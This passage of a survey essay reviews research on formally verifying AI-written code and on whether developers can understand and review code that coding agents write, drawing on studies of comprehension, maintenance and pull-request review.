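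Each library in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass generated data to some of its functions. Fuzzing means running these programs on as many inputs as time allows to look for crashes. Claude instead had to prove that no input could cause a crash, and there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of just 100 bytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions was typically about 600,000 lines long. It also says the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. Claude fixed some of the bugs before proving the corrected code.

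### What the library proofs cover

A library described as "verified" may have proofs that cover only part of it. The proofs reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) show that 239 test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The test programs use a single thread, meaning that they do one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors caused by threads interfering with each other. They also don't cover library functions that none of the test programs calls.

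Most importantly, the proofs don't show that the results are right. The first version of `split` never crashes for a group of at least one person, so it would satisfy the same kind of specification even though it loses a cent. A proof can show more if the specification requires more. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

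The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Because they cover compiled code, the compiler can't introduce an error after the proof is finished. In Bun's case, a proof about the debug build would not have covered the release build, where the assertion was missing. But a library compiled for an ordinary PC is a different program, which these proofs don't cover. Most PCs use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof for one complete x86 program running on Linux, and believes it is the first published.

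Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, combined a proof with a comparison to the old code's behaviour. It used language models to rewrite a small part of Linux, the code that reads descriptions of video devices, from C to Rust. The C code had contained two serious memory errors, recorded 16 years apart, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones. The team planned to show that the Rust version behaves like the original, then prove that it is free of this class of error. Comparing behaviour first makes sense, because a parser that rejected every device would be useless but still free of memory errors.

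### A proof about the wrong thing

A valid proof can describe something other than the program people run, because developers often translate the program into the proof assistant's language and prove the theorem about the translation. In Lean, dividing a natural number by zero gives zero, with the original number as the remainder, and subtraction stops at zero instead of going negative. Suppose an agent translates the corrected `split` into Lean line by line and tries it with 100 cents and no people. The share is 0 and there are 100 extra cents, so the Lean version returns a list of a hundred ones, which sum to 100 as the theorem requires. An agent could therefore prove that the parts always sum to the total, even for an empty group, although the Python program stops with a division error in that case.

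*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into Lean and sometimes another formal language. This led to 16 pull requests with fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, of Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real and consider the method very effective for finding more. But they say such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because the proofs are about a model and a specification that the AI wrote itself. They think proofs are becoming easy to produce and the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove.

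A proof may also cover less of a system than its announcement suggests. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in the system and explains that the verification established strong security properties for certain parts of it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but says people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and doesn't find the label reassuring by itself.

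### Do AI-written specifications match what people meant?

If an agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, one misreading can affect all three, just as it can affect both code and the tests an agent writes for it. For example, an agent asked to split a bill fairly might think the shares only have to add up to the total. It might specify only that, then write code that charges the first person everything. The proof checker would accept a proof that this code is correct, because the code meets the specification.

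*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) tested how well Claude Code writes specifications on CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programs. According to ScienceToStartup's summary, Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, and for 81.3% they also passed CLEVER's own scoring, which looks for equivalence with a reference specification. Claude may still have understood the other 17.5%, because two reasonable specifications of the same function may not be equivalent. For example, one specification of `split` could require the first person to pay the extra cent, while another could leave the order open.

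The higher figure also calls for some caution. Judging whether a specification is valid requires interpreting the written problem, and others might interpret it differently, hence the word "arguably". Benchmark problems also come with self-contained descriptions. In a company's codebase, some of what the developers want may not be written down, and an agent would have to ask about it before writing a specification.

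Developers can catch some mistakes by testing the specification itself, without reading the proof or even the code. They can pick a few answers they know to be right (such as 34, 33, 33) or wrong (such as 100, 0, 0) and check which ones the specification allows. If it allows 100, 0, 0, it is missing a requirement. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests, so it is useful even without a complete proof.

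This works only for answers that somebody thinks to try. The corrected `split` satisfies both properties, and a proof can show that it does so for every bill. But it always charges the extra cent to whoever comes first in the list. If three flatmates split a 100-cent bill every day, the first pays $3.65 more per year than either of the others. Whether that's a bug depends on what the flatmates think is fair.

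## Can developers still understand and review code they did not write?

The flatmates can't decide whether `split` is fair until somebody notices that it always charges the same person. Tests and proofs reveal this only if someone thought to check for it, so a developer needs to know both what the program is for and roughly how its code works.

### Does delegating the writing remove the understanding?

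A programmer who writes `split` by hand has to choose who pays the leftover cent. If an agent writes it, the developer can accept the function without learning that there was a choice. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes this concern in Naur's terms. Code can pass its tests even though no maintainer has formed a theory of it. The resulting debt is the gap between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain, which is easy to miss until something fails and nobody can work out why.

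One reply is that developers have always worked with a partial understanding of their systems. Goedecke says every programmer's mental model is partial, and Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rasoi*, observe that in many teams only a few people know how the whole system fits together. On this view, a developer only needs to understand enough for the job at hand. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, define individual cognitive debt as a person's insufficient understanding of a system for a specific task. By that definition, a developer who only wants to reword the receipt doesn't incur debt by not knowing how `split` works.

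The reply is right about individuals but less convincing about teams. In an ordinary team, the colleague who wrote a function can usually explain it, as group A did for Naur's compiler. If an agent wrote the function in a session that has ended, there may be nobody to ask.

### How well do people know code that AI wrote for them?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent running GPT-4.1 that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot with the same model that couldn't see their code and offered snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write most of the game themselves. The students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, mostly from memory. For example, they had to pick out functions it contained or predict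 how the page would change if a line changed.

The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately but knew their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their games, using only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started from more complete games, and the chatbot users did better once the researchers adjusted for that difference.

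Agent users who reviewed the edits more carefully understood more. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Both groups scored below the chatbot users' average. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment, so their reviewing may not be why they understood more.

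Oertel and colleagues asked 35 participants, including students, academic staff and professional developers, to write one short Java method alone and produce another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B. The researchers then planted errors in both methods, such as a number off by one or a plus changed to a minus. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

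AI help can also impair learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster, and that those who had delegated the work scored lowest. However, Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension, though a study that small could easily miss one.

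These experiments used short tasks and language models that are now old. A stronger agent could widen the gap by leaving the developer even less to do, or make it matter less by writing code that needs fewer repairs.

### Can another developer take over the code?

An author's poor memory of the code would matter less if other developers could easily work on it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI assistance. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting versions of the application to 75 new participants, who extended them without AI.

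The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. Times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code was about the same, according to a measure from CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis and employs Borg.

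Together with the student experiment, this suggests that using AI mainly reduces how well authors understand their own code and doesn't make the code harder for other developers to read. But the participants worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The result may not hold for code that an agent wrote alone.

Who wrote the code seems to matter more when an agent does the later work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found, as did Pan and colleagues, that agents did worse when they built on agents' code than when they built on people's. The clearest predictors of the worse results were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

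*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 3,238 commits and found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. These files received less maintenance than human-written ones, which could mean that they needed fewer repairs, or only that fewer people wanted to change them.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

Many teams require a second person to read a pull request before it becomes part of the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular public projects on GitHub. It also compared pull requests from agents and people in projects that had both. The table shows the share of pull requests with each kind of recorded review.

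| Pull requests | No review | AI reviewers only | At least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, shared projects | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, shared projects | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The last two rows show that, within the same projects, people were about as likely to take part in reviewing an agent's pull request as a person's. The low figure for all projects in the first row is therefore probably due more to which projects receive agents' pull requests than to how reviewers treat them. A maintainer who reads a change and approves it without commenting would also be counted as not having reviewed it.

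People did comment differently on agents' pull requests than on other people's. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so the remaining comments weren't all careful criticism. Their figures measure how often people took part in review, not how well they understood the code.

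Some open-source projects have adopted rules for AI-assisted contributions. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these rules generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result.

### How much AI-written code ships, and how closely do people read it?

In April 2026, Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% in autumn 2025, and that engineers approved it, according to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026). Google sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to publicize a high number, and "approved" could mean anything from a close reading to a glance.

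A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe gives some idea of what approval involves. LeadDev, which runs conferences and publications for engineering managers, published the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports these answers:

- 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.
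- 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.
- 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.
- 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the rest of the system.
- 47% said their organizations use coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

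CodeRabbit benefits if human reviewers appear overwhelmed, and the survey responses are opinions, not measurements. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track the defects that reach users, so most could not check whether their reviews work. The 82% is also compatible with the low rates on GitHub, since respondents were describing their workplaces and Duma and colleagues counted only visible reviews in public projects.

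Code review seems to be taking more time. In a survey by BairesDev, which sells software development services, 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than they did a year ago. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

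*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) uses the term "oversight burden" for the effort of reviewing, repairing and integrating AI's output. An agent speeds up the writing, but the speed of review still depends on how much a person can take in. If checking extra code takes longer than the agent saved by writing it, the team loses time. Gəruslu distinguishes this burden from cognitive overload, the strain of choosing among many plausible suggestions. The argument is sensible, but it rests on eight sources from summer 2025, seven of them practitioners' posts, and the paper measures neither the burden nor the overload.

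*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to committing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take 50 hours each week.

Reviewers could save time by reading only the risky parts closely if they knew which parts those were. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that a reviewer usually knows a colleague's strengths and can ask about an odd line, whereas a language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. JetBrains, which sells code editors, worked with researchers at Lund University and 17 practitioners on a proposal for review tools that mark the risk in each part of a change. Such marks would help only if they were accurate. The models that reviewed code in BOBA-Bench were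 right only slightly more often than chance, so a language model's own estimate of risk may not be reliable.

### Comparing the code with the developer's picture

Other tools help developers check a system's structure without reading every line of code. One of them, the software reflexion model, predates coding agents. The developer lists the system's main parts and the connections they expect between them, a program extracts the real connections from the source code, and the tool shows where the two differ.

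In the shop, the developer expects `receipt.py` to use `cart.py`, and `cart.py` to use `catalog.py`. Suppose an agent has written its own sum in `receipt.py` instead of calling `total`. The comparison would look like this:

| Connection | Developer's picture | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cart.py` uses `catalog.py` | yes | yes | agrees |
| `receipt.py` uses `cart.py` | yes | no | missing |
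| `receipt.py` uses `catalog.py` | no | yes | unexpected |

The last two rows show the duplicated sum, even though every receipt is still correct. The developer then has to decide whether the code or the picture is wrong. The comparison would not show a switch from cents to tenths of a cent, because that switch doesn't change any connections.

Rasoi, which Sahni and colleagues built in 2026, instead compares the code before and after an agent's edit. It draws a map of the system and highlights the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can start with an overview of the system and its outside services, then zoom in on individual components. Developers don't describe their understanding of the system in advance, so they have to notice for themselves when a highlighted change is unexpected.

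Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, with agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust. Rasoi's map showed that something had disappeared, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another had asked for a program to be split into modules, but saw no new parts on the map and became suspicious before running the code, which was broken.

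Ten of the twelve developers agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, but only two said it increased their trust in the agent. Eight found it most useful at specific moments, such as after a large change, rather than throughout their work. The study had no comparison group, and nobody tested whether the developers' understanding had improved. It therefore shows that some developers find such maps useful, but not how many mistakes the maps would catch.

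### Plans, small changes and explanations

Developers can also stay informed by agreeing on a plan with the agent before it writes any code. If the shop's agent proposes to waive shipping on orders of "more than $50", the developer can correct the plan to "$50 or more". *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites research suggesting that experienced developers control agents mainly by writing prompts, approving plans and checking the result. In a survey of 21 experienced agent users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of the codebase, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. This is evidence of what developers do and want, but not that plans prevent errors. Balepur and colleagues list how planning features affect understanding as a question for future research.

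Developers are often advised to keep each change small, but the evidence for this is similarly thin. Gəruslu recommends narrow requests, such as a test for one named method, over "Write a complete backend for a shopping cart system in Java." A narrow request leaves less to read, and the developer can more easily say what the result should be. In the closest experimental evidence, from Balepur and colleagues, agent users understood their code better when its main file was shorter, but the researchers didn't vary the length themselves. In the LeadDev survey, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown.

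Teams that can't read every change can choose which ones to review by the part of the system they affect. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that an engineer responsible for the area should review changes to payments, permissions, database structure and interfaces shared with other programs. CodeRabbit releases most low-risk changes without human review. This approach doesn't rely on a language model's confidence, but Gill gave no figures on how many defects get through.

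Better evidence supports requiring developers to explain code before they accept it. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this with 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses, who had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling app. One group worked without AI and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. A third used the same model but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before adding it. GPT-4o judged the explanations and asked guiding questions when one fell short. Sankaranarayanan then removed everyone's AI access, planted a bug in each app and gave participants 30 minutes to fix it.

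| Group | Score for the app | Average minutes to build it | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88.4 | 18 of 26 |
| AI | 92.4% | 48.2 | 6 of 26 |
| AI, explanations required | 89.1% | 64.6 | 16 of 26 |

The explanations added about 16 minutes, but participants were then almost as able to fix the bug as those who had written their code by hand. The test may overstate the benefit. The bug made an enrolled course vanish when the page reloaded, because the app no longer waited for its database before updating the display. The standard prompt for an explanation had asked how the code handled such updates, so it may have pointed participants to the faulty code. The participants were also novices, and nobody has shown that the same requirement helps professionals working on large systems.

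Asking the agent to explain code may not work as well as explaining it oneself. In Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted group, the six who fixed the bug had asked many more explanatory questions than the others. But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code answered 64% of the comprehension questions correctly, about the same as those who pasted in the task description (65%).

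*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' accounts, recommends that before merging a change, developers explain in their own words what it does and why they chose that approach. If they can't, the team should treat this as a gap in understanding to close, not a reason to reject the code. In the shop, a developer who explains `amount > 5000` as "orders over $50 ship free" might notice that the request said "$50 or more", even though the agent's own test passed.
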